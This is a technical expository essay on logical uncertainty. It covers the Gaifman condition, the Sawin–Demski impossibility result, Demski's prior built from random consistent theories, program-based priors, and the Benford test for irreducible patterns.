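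Cournot held that an event of probability close to 0, singled out in advance, will not happen. It follows that whatever is possible should have positive probability. In the strong form of this principle, every sentence that holds in some model must have positive probability. Hutter and colleagues note that this contradicts the Gaifman condition. For example, some models of PA satisfy the negation of C₁, so the strong form gives that negation a positive probability, while the Gaifman condition gives it 0. They therefore use a weaker form that is compatible with the condition. Since the condition gives no probability to models in which the only counterexamples to a universal claim lack names, we can at most require a positive probability for every sentence that holds in one of the other models.

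Hutter and colleagues prove that distributions meeting all their criteria exist, and they construct one explicitly. To fit it to particular knowledge, they take the distributions that agree with the given probabilities and choose the one closest to the original, as measured by relative entropy. This answers their question in principle, but they only briefly discuss how a reasoning agent might approximate the answer. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that the distribution has no computable approximation.

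### Collapse into arithmetical truth

The condition looks harmless for ravens, but in arithmetic it removes all uncertainty. If P is coherent over PA and meets the Gaifman condition, then P gives probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Mercier and colleagues prove this without assuming a fixed domain. (Their theorem as printed multiplies probabilities in the rule for exclusive statements, where they must mean a sum. With a product, P(φ) times P(not φ) would be 1, and every statement would be certain.)

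The proof works by counting quantifiers, which are the phrases "for every x" and "there is an x". Every arithmetical statement is provably equivalent to one that starts with a row of quantifiers and ends with a condition that a program can check. Coherence gives equivalent statements the same probability, so we only need to consider statements in this form.

A statement with no quantifiers is a claim about one finite calculation. PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so coherence alone gives it the right probability.

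Now suppose P gives the right value to every statement with k quantifiers, and consider a statement "for every x, F(x)" with k + 1 quantifiers.

- If the statement is false, then F(m) is false for some number m. F(m) has only k quantifiers, so its probability is 0. The universal statement implies F(m), so its probability is 0 too.
- If the statement is true, then F(0), F(1) and all the other instances are true, and each has probability 1. By Fréchet's lower bound, x + y − 1, two statements of probability 1 have a conjunction of probability 1. Repeating this shows that "F(0) and … and F(n)" has probability 1 for every n. The limit is 1, and by the Gaifman condition so is the probability of the universal statement.

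A statement that begins with "there is an x" is equivalent to the negation of one that begins with "for every x" and has the same number of quantifiers, so its value is 1 minus the value of that "for every x" statement. The result therefore holds for k + 1 quantifiers and, by induction on k, for any number.

The argument used the Gaifman condition only in the case of a true universal statement. The condition puts all the weight on a single completion, the set of truths about the ordinary numbers. So C₁ and C₂ can no longer have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, and the twin prime conjecture has probability 0 or 1, though nobody knows which.

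Such an assignment describes an agent that has finished checking infinitely many cases. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the agent must have tested every even number to be certain of it in this way. The twin prime conjecture requires more checking, because ruling out further pairs beyond a given x takes an infinite search, and there are infinitely many values of x. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" requires infinitely many searches of the previous kind. An agent that had completed them all would have no logical uncertainty left about arithmetic, though it could still be unsure about empirical claims, such as those about ravens.

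Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows how far out of reach this is. Tarski proved that if we number all the statements of arithmetic, no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the numbers of the true statements. If such a formula existed, we could use self-reference to write a statement λ equivalent to "the number of λ does not satisfy True", and λ would be true exactly when it was not.

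Suppose a program's guesses Mₙ(φ) converge to P(φ) for a coherent P that meets the Gaifman condition. Since P(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, φ is true exactly when there is an N such that Mₙ(φ) is above 1/2 for every n greater than N. The language of arithmetic can express what a program outputs, so it could define truth for its own sentences, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Therefore no program's guesses converge to such a P. Giving the program a halting oracle doesn't help, nor does an oracle for programs that themselves use a halting oracle, or any oracle reached by repeating this step finitely many times, because arithmetic can also define what programs with these oracles compute.

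### Asking only for the true Π1 statements

The induction applies the Gaifman condition repeatedly, to statements with more and more quantifiers. A weaker requirement applies it only when each instance is a checkable fact. Every true Π1 statement should then have limiting probability 1, since all of its instances are theorems. I will call this requirement universal learning. It is easy to meet on its own. The earlier ratings, which start at 1 and drop to 0 only if a refutation is found, already meet it.

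A July 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) led to a result by Sawin and Demski about combining universal learning with approximability and a little coherence. According to the abstract of MIRI's *New report*, which presents the result, an agent that converges towards certainty on true Π1 statements and has "some plausible coherence properties" must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements. Three premises are enough to derive this.

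1. Approximability: a program outputs guesses Mₙ(φ) that converge to P(φ) for every φ.
2. Universal learning: if χ is a true Π1 statement, then P(χ) = 1.
3. Exclusion: if PA proves that χ and ψ are not both true, and P(χ) = 1, then P(ψ) = 0.

Exclusion is a small part of coherence that does not even require theorems to have probability 1. This fits Garrabrant and colleagues' account of the theorem, in which only "a very weak form" of coherence in the limit is necessary.

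Choose any small positive number ε, such as 1/100. A statement can refer to itself by the same technique that lets a program use its own text, so we can write a statement ψ that is provably equivalent to the claim that the program's guess about ψ falls below ε infinitely often. Formally, the claim is that for every m there is an n greater than m such that Mₙ(ψ) < ε. This is a Π2 statement, because we can check any particular guess by running the program.

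Suppose ψ is false. Then there is some number m₀ after which the guess Mₙ(ψ) never falls below ε. Let χ be the statement "for every n greater than m₀, Mₙ(ψ) is at least ε". This is a true Π1 statement, so by universal learning its probability is 1. PA proves that χ and ψ are not both true, so by exclusion the probability of ψ is 0. The guesses about ψ therefore converge to 0, so they are eventually all below ε. This contradicts the choice of m₀, so ψ must be true.

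Since ψ is true, the guesses at its probability fall below ε infinitely often. A convergent sequence that does this cannot have a limit above ε, so P(ψ) is at most ε. Thus ψ is a true Π2 statement whose limiting probability is at most 1/100, or whatever other number we chose for ε.

ψ is short, as the abstract says, so its low probability is not a penalty for complexity. Many priors deliberately give long statements low probability because there are so many of them. But the length of ψ depends mainly on the length of the program, and writing 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in place of 1/100 adds only a few symbols.

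A small change to ψ gives a true statement whose probability is exactly 0. Let ψ₀ be the statement that for every k ≥ 1 there is an n greater than k such that Mₙ(ψ₀) is below 1/k. If ψ₀ were false, for some k every guess after the kth would be at least 1/k. That would be a true Π1 statement incompatible with ψ₀, so the guesses would converge to 0 and eventually fall below 1/k, a contradiction. So ψ₀ is true, and the guesses for it come arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily late stages. Since they converge, P(ψ₀) = 0.

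If an agent with these probabilities has probabilities for ψ₀ and its negation that add to 1, it is certain in the limit that its guesses for ψ₀ stay above some positive bound, when in fact they go to 0. If it also gives probability 0 to whatever PA refutes, then for each particular bound, it is certain in the limit that its guesses don't stay above it, even though it is certain that such a bound exists.

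### What to give up

Any assignment that never gives probability 0 to a truth must violate approximability, universal learning or exclusion. One response is to let some truth have probability 0, which means giving up non-dogmatism, the rule that statements the theory leaves undecided must not have limiting probabilities of 0 or 1. This rule extends Cromwell's law to mathematics. Cromwell's law is Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to give probability 1 only to logical truths and 0 only to logical falsehoods.

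Strictly, universal learning breaks the rule even without Sawin and Demski's theorem. C₁ is undecidable in PA, and if it is true, universal learning gives it probability 1. That certainty is defensible, because C₁ is true in that case, but the theorem shows that the agent must also be certain of something false. An agent that reasons about its own future beliefs has to deal with statements like ψ₀, even if, as a defender might object, ψ₀ is an artificial statement about the agent's own guesses and of no interest to anyone who cares about primes. The agent also cannot correct the mistake by conditioning, since the probability of ψ₀ given any evidence of positive probability is still 0.

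Garrabrant and colleagues state that approximability, coherence in the limit and learning from instances cannot all hold together, even if we give up non-dogmatism. We can prove this for universal learning by giving the earlier program R a halting oracle.

Suppose that P is coherent over PA, approximable, and assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 statement. By the limit lemma, a program with a halting oracle can compute P to within 1/4. Let R be a program that uses this oracle to estimate the probability of "R outputs 1" to within 1/4 and then, as before, outputs whichever of 0 and 1 makes the estimate wrong by at least 1/2. R queries the oracle finitely many times. If the oracle answers that a program halts, PA can prove it. If it answers that a program runs forever, that answer is a true Π1 statement, so P assigns it probability 1. R's output follows in PA from these answers, so P assigns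 "R outputs 1" the correct value, 1 or 0. The estimate is therefore off by at least 1/2, which contradicts its being within 1/4 of P's value.

The three premises of Sawin and Demski's argument are nevertheless consistent, because exclusion is much weaker than coherence. For example, a program can rate each Π1 statement at 1 until it finds a counterexample, and rate every other statement at 0. The ratings converge and satisfy universal learning. They also satisfy exclusion, since only true statements end up with probability 1, and a statement incompatible with a truth is false and ends up with 0. But the program gives 0 to many theorems, so it is incoherent, as any approximable assignment with universal learning must be.

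Giving up exclusion as well would avoid the 0 for ψ₀, but it would make the agent flagrantly incoherent. The agent would be certain of some χ while giving a positive probability, say 0.01, to a statement ψ that PA proves incompatible with χ. At its limiting probabilities, it would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if χ is true, and a cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if ψ is true. At most one of the tickets can pay out, so the agent would lose at least a cent. Finite reasoners are incoherent all the time, and it may seem pedantic to insist that they stop in the limit, but this incoherence is easy to exploit. The bookmaker needs only a short proof that the two statements conflict, which the agent could have found too, whereas for the bet on a far digit of π he had to know the digit.

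Hutter and colleagues' distribution keeps coherence and learning but gives up approximability. This makes sense if the aim is to specify ideal probabilities and leave others to find methods that do well by that standard. Garrabrant and colleagues object that a method for refining beliefs must at least be computable to have any hope of being practical. A further objection is that in arithmetic, the full Gaifman condition forces the ideal probabilities to be 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, so the specification gives no guidance beyond believing what is true.

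Universal learning without the rest of the Gaifman condition requires less computational power. We can start from PA together with all true Π1 statements and build an infinite mixture of completions as before, but with an oracle that determines whether programs equipped with a halting oracle ever stop. The mixture is coherent, gives every true Π1 statement probability 1, and gives every true statement positive probability. No program's guesses converge to it. Applying the limit lemma twice shows that each probability is the limit of a sequence of estimates, but a program can reach each estimate only as the limit of another sequence.

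Gaifman and Snir knew that no formula of arithmetic could define their assignments, so they used a weaker notion of definability. They called a sentence elementary empirical if it is built from claims such as "raven 5 is black" using "not", "and", "or" and "if", with no quantifiers. They showed that the probabilities of these sentences determine all the others, because the Gaifman condition reduces quantified claims to limits of unquantified ones and the truths of arithmetic are fixed from the start. They then counted an assignment as definable if arithmetic can define its values on the elementary empirical sentences alone.

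The fair-coin assignment for ravens shows how much this leaves out. It is computable, not just definable, on elementary empirical sentences, since any particular pattern of colours for n ravens has probability 2⁻ⁿ. But for a statement of arithmetic C, the sentence "raven 5 is black, and C" has probability 1/2 if C is true and 0 if C is false. Anyone who could approximate such probabilities for every C could therefore decide every question in arithmetic.

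Mercier and colleagues object that the proposal removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language. Putnam had asked for an inductive logic that could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities were in some sense accessible, and arithmetic supplied the expressive power. The only arithmetic in elementary empirical sentences is names for numbers, so the accessible probabilities cover only the simplest claims.

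This is a little harsh. If the elementary probabilities are computable, a program can also approach the probability of "for every x, raven x is black exactly when x is prime", because the probability that the first n ravens fit the pattern falls toward it as n grows. But each further alternation of quantifiers adds another limit. Mercier and colleagues consider a compromise that covers arithmetical statements up to some fixed level of complexity, for which arithmetic can define truth. They reject it because computable probabilities would then extend only to statements that a finite calculation can settle. The proposal doesn't help with logical uncertainty in any case, because in every assignment in Gaifman and Snir's framework the agent already knows all the truths of arithmetic.

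Garrabrant and colleagues and Mercier and colleagues instead give up learning from instances. An assignment can then be coherent, approximable and non-dogmatic at once, like the infinite mixture of completions in the previous section. The drawback is that the agent may remain unsure of a universal claim in the limit even though it is certain of every instance. For example, with P(C₁) = 0.95, the agent gives probability 1 to "none of the first 10¹⁰⁰ texts is a proof of 0 = 1", and to the same claim for every larger number, but it still gives probability 0.05 to the claim that such a proof exists.

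One defence of this is that no agent ever finishes checking all the instances, and the doubt never leads it to expect a contradiction within any particular bound. Logical induction likewise learns to trust such bounded claims but keeps its limiting probability for C₁ below 1. The defence doesn't explain where the 0.95 comes from. The instances of C₁ have probability 1 from the start, so conditioning on them changes nothing, and the agent's confidence in PA depends entirely on how the assignment divides its weight among completions.

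## An approximable distribution built from random consistent theories

The mixtures of completions described earlier took their weights from an arbitrary choice or from the order of a list. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, bases the weights on simplicity instead. He builds a theory by drawing statements at random, with short statements more likely than long ones, and defines a statement's probability as the chance that it ends up in the theory. Over a theory T such as PA, the construction goes as follows.

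1. Start with the axioms of T. (Demski himself started with none.)
2. Draw a statement at random.
3. If it is consistent with T and everything kept so far, keep it. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The draws are independent, and the same statement can come up many times. Demski generates each statement from a simple random grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed probability. For example, when a symbol needs a number, the grammar repeatedly either adds one of the ten digits or stops, and each of these eleven options has probability 1/11. The number 7 therefore has probability 1/121, and 42 has probability 1/1,331. Every statement has a positive probability of being drawn, and longer statements are generally less likely.

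With probability 1, this process produces a completion of T. For any statement φ, both φ and "not φ" come up again and again. If the process discards φ, then T and the statements kept by that point refute φ, so the process keeps "not φ" the next time it comes up. It therefore always keeps one of the two, and it can't keep both because they contradict each other. The whole theory is consistent because step 3 keeps every finite stage consistent.

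The process thus picks a completion at random, so its probabilities are coherent by Gaifman's theorem. They are also non-dogmatic. An undecidable statement and its negation can each be drawn first, so neither has probability 0.

### Replacing the halting oracle with a limited search

Step 3 requires a halting oracle to check consistency, as Lindenbaum's construction did. The rest of the process is computable. With the oracle, we can go through the possible sequences of draws, see which ones put φ in the theory and which put in its negation, and stop when the sequences that have settled neither have a total probability below 2⁻ⁿ. This gives P(φ) to within 2⁻ⁿ, so by the limit lemma P is approximable. (A later variant, in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, requires only consistency under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check.)

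Demski also gives a program that approximates P directly. To estimate P(φ), it draws statements one at a time and adds each to a theory, then searches for a contradiction for a limited time t. If it finds one, it removes the latest statement. Once the theory contains φ or its negation, the program records which one, clears the theory, increases t and starts again. Its estimate of P(φ) is the proportion of runs that ended with φ.

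Early runs may keep statements that contradict each other because the search stops too soon, but every contradiction has a finite proof. For any small ε, we can choose finitely many sequences of draws that settle φ and have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. These sequences contain finitely many contradictions, and once t is large enough to find them all, the program treats the sequences exactly as the oracle would. The faulty early runs' share of the total therefore tends to zero.

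The program as printed needs two small repairs. First, it ends a run when the latest draw was φ or its negation, even if it has just discarded that statement. It should end the run only if it has kept the statement. Second, a run can get stuck when the kept statements contradict each other in a way that takes too long to find, while short proofs rule out both φ and its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues guard against this in *Inductive Coherence* by rejecting any set from which the search can refute both a statement and its negation, even if it has not found a contradiction in the set itself.

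### What happens when the program finds a proof

Suppose the program draws only from A, not-A, B and not-B, with equal chances, and "A implies B" is a theorem it has not yet proved. Until it finds a proof, it rejects only the pairs A with not-A and B with not-B. The four remaining combinations have probability 1/4 each, so P(A) = P(B) = 1/2.

Once the program has the proof, it also rejects not-B after A, and A after not-B. Rerunning the process now gives four cases, depending on the first draw.

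- If it is A (probability 1/4), B must follow.
- If it is not-A (1/4), B and not-B are equally likely, with 1/8 each.
- If it is B (1/4), A and not-A are equally likely, with 1/8 each.
- If it is not-B (1/4), not-A must follow.

Adding up the cases gives P(A) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and P(B) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. Conditioning the old distribution on "A implies B" would have given P(A) = 1/3 and P(B) = 2/3.

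| Combination | Before the proof | After rerunning | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| not-A and B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| not-A and not-B | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| A and not-B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods differ in what they do with the 1/4 that belonged to the impossible combination, "A and not-B". Conditioning scales up the other three in proportion, so they stay equal. Rerunning moves the weight according to the order of the draws. Half of the runs that used to end in "A and not-B" drew A first, and these now end in "A and B". The other half drew not-B first and now end in "not-A and not-B", so "not-A and B" gains no weight.

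The program therefore recalculates the whole distribution with one more constraint when it finds a proof, rather than treating the proof as Bayesian evidence. Demski's *The Two Update Problem Part 1* describes the same difference between adopting a statement as an axiom and conditioning on it. If "A implies B" were an undecidable assumption rather than a theorem, adding it to T would give A a probability of 3/8, while conditioning on it would give 1/3. For a finite list of axioms, we could remove this difference by defining the distribution over T as the axiom-free distribution conditioned on T. Demski thinks this misses the point, because the program would still incorporate each new proof in a non-Bayesian way.

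Paul Christiano's "paradox of ignorance", which Demski retells, suggests why this might matter. Two agents approximate the same distribution over PA, one with much more computing power than the other. They want to know whether F(x) holds for every x. It does, but PA can't prove it. Both have a machine that computes F(x) but takes longer for larger x. The weaker agent can run the machine on many small numbers and condition on the results. The stronger agent has already proved these cases, so they have probability 1 and conditioning on them changes nothing. It has to wait for the machine to reach large numbers, so it could end up less confident in the universal claim than the weaker agent. Demski says this argument is far from a formal proof. The paradox would disappear if proving an instance raised the universal claim's probability by as much as conditioning on it does.

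Proving an instance of a generalization at least never lowers the generalization's probability. *The Two Update Problem Monotonicity* shows that under Demski's distribution, adding consequences of φ to the starting axioms cannot reduce the probability of φ. The proof compares two runs with the same draws, one with the extra axioms and one without. If the run without them ends with φ in the theory, the theory also contains φ's consequences, so starting with them doesn't change the result. If that run ends without φ, the extra axioms can only change the result by getting φ into the theory. In the example, "A implies B" is a consequence of B and also of not-A, and rerunning the process with it as an axiom raises the probability of each from 1/2 to 5/8. Conditioning on it would have raised each to 2/3.

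Conditioning on every proof also has problems. In *The Two Update Problem Part 2*, Demski considers giving every statement an independent probability of 1/2 and then conditioning on proofs as they arrive. A proof that A implies some new statement halves the odds of A, and a proof that some new statement implies A doubles them. There are infinitely many proofs of each kind, because A implies "A or ψ" and follows from "A and ψ" for every ψ. The odds of an undecidable A therefore never settle at a value strictly between 0 and 1, and someone who controls the order of the proofs can drive them in either direction. Rerunning avoids this because the limit depends only on which statements contradict each other, not on when the program finds the contradictions.

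### Drawing programs instead of statements

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues replace the random statements with random programs. A universal machine like the one used to define the universal semimeasure reads coin tosses and prints a possibly infinite list of statements. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds every statement on it, and otherwise it adds none. The process then draws again. For each statement φ, some program prints only φ, so either φ or its negation still gets in eventually, and the result is still a random completion. If a program that prints only φ is k bits long and φ is consistent with T, the probability of φ is at least 2⁻ᵏ.

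*The Two Update Problem Part 3* explains how the idea arose. The original hope was to condition a distribution like Solomonoff's on the laws of logic, with the nth bit giving the truth value of the nth statement. That fails because no program can print a completion of PA in order. A program can list theorems in whatever order it finds them, but it may never print either X or not-X, and then their probabilities add to less than 1. Drawing one program after another fills these gaps.

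The main gain is for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as PA, which has a separate axiom of induction for each formula. No consistent finite set of statements in the language of arithmetic implies all of PA's axioms. If we start from pure logic and draw single statements, we can reach PA only through infinitely many suitable draws, so the simple lower bound from the first draw no longer applies. But a short program can print all of PA's axioms, so one draw is enough, and PA as a whole has positive probability. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* presents this as the key advance over the 2012 version. The difference is smaller if the language has spare predicate symbols, as Demski's does. Stephen Kleene showed in 1952 that a single statement can use extra predicates to replace infinitely many axioms, so drawing such a statement once would also be enough.

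Programs also let the approximation assign high probability to theorems before their proofs can be found. Suppose a fast program prints a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … whose shortest proofs soon become far too long to find. At stage n, the approximation uses 2ⁿ random inputs, so as n grows, this program is nearly certain to be among the early draws. Its output is consistent with T, so it can conflict only with the output of an earlier program that contradicts T, and a long enough search identifies such programs. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the probability of φₙ at stage n tends to 1, even if no proof of φₙ can be found by then. The approximation is impractical to compute because it averages over all possible combinations of inputs, each 2ⁿ bits long. At n = 5, there are already 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations.

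Adding an axiom still differs from conditioning when we draw programs, and in some cases the difference is very large. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a sequence of tosses of a coin that lands on "true" 30% of the time. Suppose we add each outcome as an axiom. A program that guesses every toss survives only if all its guesses are right. If it guesses at random with the correct frequency, and 30 of the first 100 tosses were true, it survives with probability 0.3³⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰, or about 3 in 10²⁷. A program that prints nothing about the first 100 tosses and then guesses the next one needs only to specify the number 101, which takes a few bits. Such programs come to dominate the predictions, even though their guesses do not depend on the earlier tosses.

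*Modified Demski Prior Problem*, a later correction, points out that the argument fails if we condition on the tosses. When a program leaves the first 100 tosses open, later draws have to fill them in, and those draws must also match the observed results. Programs that leave the tosses open therefore lose weight about as fast as the others.

### An opinion about which completion holds

Demski's distribution assigns probabilities to which completion of T holds, weighted by simplicity. As with any coherent assignment, only statements undecidable in T can be uncertain. A claim gets more weight if a short statement or program adds it to the theory.

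This can leave doubt about a universal claim even after every instance has been confirmed. Let F be a predicate that the axioms leave open, such as "raven number x is black", and consider the statement "F(0) holds, F(x + 1) holds whenever F(x) does, but F fails for some x". The statement is consistent as long as induction does not apply to F, because the counterexample can be one of the extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. It is also short, so it has positive probability. It implies F(0), F(1) and every later instance but contradicts the universal claim, so the probability that all ravens are black does not approach 1, however many black ravens are observed. Demski acknowledges that his distribution lacks this form of learning. He thinks the result fits the semantics of first-order logic but is undesirable in other cases.

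Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, reports another odd consequence, which Christiano noticed first. Suppose the axioms leave F open and we condition on the claim that F holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. We would like F(1) to have a probability of about 0.9, but under Demski's distribution it stays near 0.5. Fair coin tosses almost never come out 90% heads in so long a sequence, so nearly all the weight on the claim comes from runs that drew the claim itself early. In such a run, each F(x) is still decided by a fair coin toss until the 10⁹⁹ permitted failures are used up. Numbers that are easy to describe tend to come up before then, so the distribution makes them likely exceptions to the trend for that reason alone.

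The estimates a program produces while approximating these probabilities are steps in a calculation. In the example with A and B, the initial estimate of 1/2 for each reflects which conflicts the search had missed, and the probabilities defined by the process were 3/8 and 5/8 from the start. Demski hoped the intermediate estimates would also reflect evidence short of proof. If a universal claim has a proof that is too long to find, he expects its estimated probability to rise as the program verifies more instances, though he says that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues count his proposal among those that, like Good's rule, leave open what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

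## Why convergence says little about beliefs held along the way

If an assignment is approximable, the guesses about each statement eventually converge, but an agent that has to act usually needs a good guess much sooner. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of an agent that can sort a set of data with either quicksort or mergesort. It could find out which is faster on this data by running both, but by then the data would be sorted and the answer useless. The agent needs a reasonable probability that quicksort is faster before it runs either one, and it will need another when it has different data to sort.

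### Rows and the diagonal

Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are theorems of PA, and a search for proofs reaches a proof of φₙ on day 2ⁿ. A simple reasoner gives each statement probability 0 until it proves it, and 1 from then on.

| Statement | Day of proof | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | … | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 2 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
| φ₂ | 4 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | … | 1 |
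| φ₃ | 8 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | … | 1 |
| φ₄ | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | … | 1 |

Convergence concerns a single row, followed to the right forever. Each row approaches the limiting belief in its statement, written P∞(φ). Here every limiting belief is 1, which is correct. The bold entries on the diagonal are timely beliefs, written Pₙ(φₙ), the probabilities on day n for the nth statement, and they are all 0. The reasoner is wrong about φ₁₀ on day 10 and stays wrong until day 1,024. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a reasoner of this kind in *Logical Induction* and say that the hard part is recognising the pattern before slow deduction reaches it.

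This reasoner is incoherent, since it gives 0 to both an undecidable statement and its negation, but coherence in the limit would not improve the diagonal. If a program's guesses Mₙ converge to a coherent assignment P, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is a list of different statements that a program can print, we can replace each guess Mₙ(φₙ) with any number we like, say 0, and leave all other guesses alone. Each row changes in at most one place, so its limit stays the same. The new program still approximates P, and its timely beliefs are the numbers we chose. We could also overwrite the first 2ⁿ entries of the nth row, or the first 10¹⁰⁰ⁿ, without changing any limit.

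For example, suppose f is a program that takes a number, always stops and prints a number. A reasoner may assign 100% to both "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" until it has computed f(7), then switch to the correct values. Both probabilities converge, and their limits can belong to a coherent assignment. But if f(7) takes a century to compute, the reasoner spends that century certain of two statements that plainly can't both be true, and a bookmaker who knows nothing about f(7) could exploit this.

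A rule like Good's, which enforces a logical relation once the reasoner has proved it, would catch this error because the proof that the two statements conflict is short. It would miss a conflict whose proof is longer than the calculation.

MIRI distinguishes two kinds of pattern that a reasoner should notice in claims before it can tell whether they are true. One is a logical relation between claims, such as that "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" cannot both be true. The other is how often claims of a certain type turn out to be true.

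### The Benford test

If a question belongs to a class in which 25% of the answers have been yes, a quick guess should be close to 0.25. Convergence does not require this, because the probability for each decidable question converges to 0 or 1 whatever the early guesses were. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a test of whether quick guesses match such frequencies.

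According to Benford's law, the first digit of a number from many natural collections is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 this is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. The test uses powers of 3 written 3 ↑ⁿ 3, which quickly become too large to compute. With one arrow, 3 ↑ k is 3ᵏ. With two, 3 ↑↑ k is a tower of k 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and every further arrow repeats the previous operation. The first number is 27, the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s, whose first digit probably nobody will ever know.

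Let βₙ be the statement "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1". The statements β₁ and β₂ are false. For β₃, the only reasonable probability to assign quickly seems to be about 0.301, the fraction of powers of 3 that start with a 1. The sequence 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is conjectured, but not known, to follow Benford's law too, but any sequence that follows the law and grows fast enough would work equally well as an example.

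The test uses a numbered list of all statements in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The reasoner receives a number N and must return a probability for the Nth statement within a time limit that depends on N. Each statement gets only one probability, so the test measures convergence across different statements rather than across repeated estimates for the same statement. The reasoner passes if its probabilities for β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on converge to log₁₀ 2. The time limit may grow very fast, but no faster than a function with some fixed number of arrows. The numbers in the test gain an arrow at every step, so calculating them directly eventually exceeds the time limit.

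A program could pass the test by recognising these statements and printing log₁₀ 2 to more and more decimal places. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a general test, which requires a program's probabilities to converge to the right limit on every sequence that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern.

The right overall frequency is not enough to make a probability reasonable. "The number n is even" is true for half of all n, but 1/2 is a poor answer to any of these questions, because a fast program can pick out the true cases. In an irreducible pattern with probability p, no fast program can pick out a part with a different frequency. More exactly, ZFC must prove or refute every statement in the pattern, and a program must be able to recognise the members within a time limit T(N). Now let W be any program, k bits long, that selects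 members of the pattern within the same limit, and let r be the fraction of theorems among the first m that it selects. There must be a constant c, the same for all W and all m ≥ 3, such that

|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

With c = 1 and a 100-bit program, r may differ from p by about 0.16 after a million statements, and by about 0.002 after ten billion. The formula allows a larger difference for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will make a lucky selection. It comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency in a run of coin tosses strays from its expected value. In the preprint of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) prove that if independent coin tosses decided which statements were theorems, the result would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. They assume,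 without proof, that the statements βₙ also form an irreducible pattern.

### The algorithm that passes

The algorithm looks for a reference class, a set of similar statements whose known answers it can use. To judge statement N, it tries each of the fractions 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 as a candidate P. It also tries every program of up to log N bits that accepts N within the time limit T(N), treating each as a class that contains the statement.

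For each pair of programs X and Y, the algorithm goes through the earlier statements that both accept, in order, until it reaches one that it cannot prove or refute within the time limit. Let Q be the number of statements it has settled by then, and F the fraction of them that are theorems. The candidate P gets a penalty for this pair, which is the larger of two numbers: the length of X in bits, and

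|F − P| · √Q / (length of Y · √(log log Q)).

For each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the smallest penalty. P's final score is the largest of these penalties, and the algorithm outputs the P with the lowest score. X represents a simple class in which the frequency seems to be P, and Y is used to check for a part of that class where the frequency is different.

Suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern S with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises S.

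- A candidate very close to p keeps a low score. For any Y, we can choose Z as X. The statements that Z and Y both accept are a fast selection from S, so F is close to p, and the penalty stays below some constant C for every N.
- A candidate that differs from p by at least ε eventually scores C or more. Consider the case where Y is Z. If X has C bits or more, its length alone makes the penalty at least C. Only finitely many programs are shorter. For each of them that still accepts members of S, F approaches p while Q grows without limit, so the second number also passes C.

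For large enough N in S, the output is therefore within ε of p.

The running time is of the order of T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N). One factor of N comes from the candidates, two from the choices of X and Y, and one from the earlier statements. Each simulation contributes the remaining factor of up to T(N) · log T(N). The N⁴ alone is prohibitive. If the list is in order of length, a statement of 100 bits has a number near 2¹⁰⁰, so the algorithm may need about 10¹²⁰ simulations to judge it. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that a program can pass the test in a very general case, not that this one is practical. Their result was not obvious, as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an earlier attempt modelled on Solomonoff induction that fails the test, and calls the failure surprising.

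### Undecidable statements under the Benford algorithm

The algorithm judges each statement only once, so it doesn't produce a row of probabilities for a statement that could converge. As a substitute, the preprint repeatedly adds double negations to a statement ψ, giving "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ", and so on. These statements all mean the same thing, but they have different numbers on the list, and the algorithm has more time to judge later ones. The algorithm converges on ψ if its probabilities for these statements converge.

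If ψ is a theorem, so are all its double negations. The frequency of theorems in any selection from them is exactly 1, so they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the algorithm's probability for ψ converges to 1. If ψ is refutable, that probability converges to 0 for the same reason.

If ψ is undecidable, its double negations are not an irreducible pattern, because ZFC settles none of them. The algorithm also gets no data from them, because its count of settled statements stops at the first one it cannot settle. Q therefore stays at 0 for the class of double negations of ψ, however long it runs. The algorithm's answers then depend on whatever other classes contain these statements, and as N grows, the best-scoring classes may keep changing. The preprint leaves open whether the probabilities converge at all, and whether any program can pass the general test and also converge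 to a coherent assignment.

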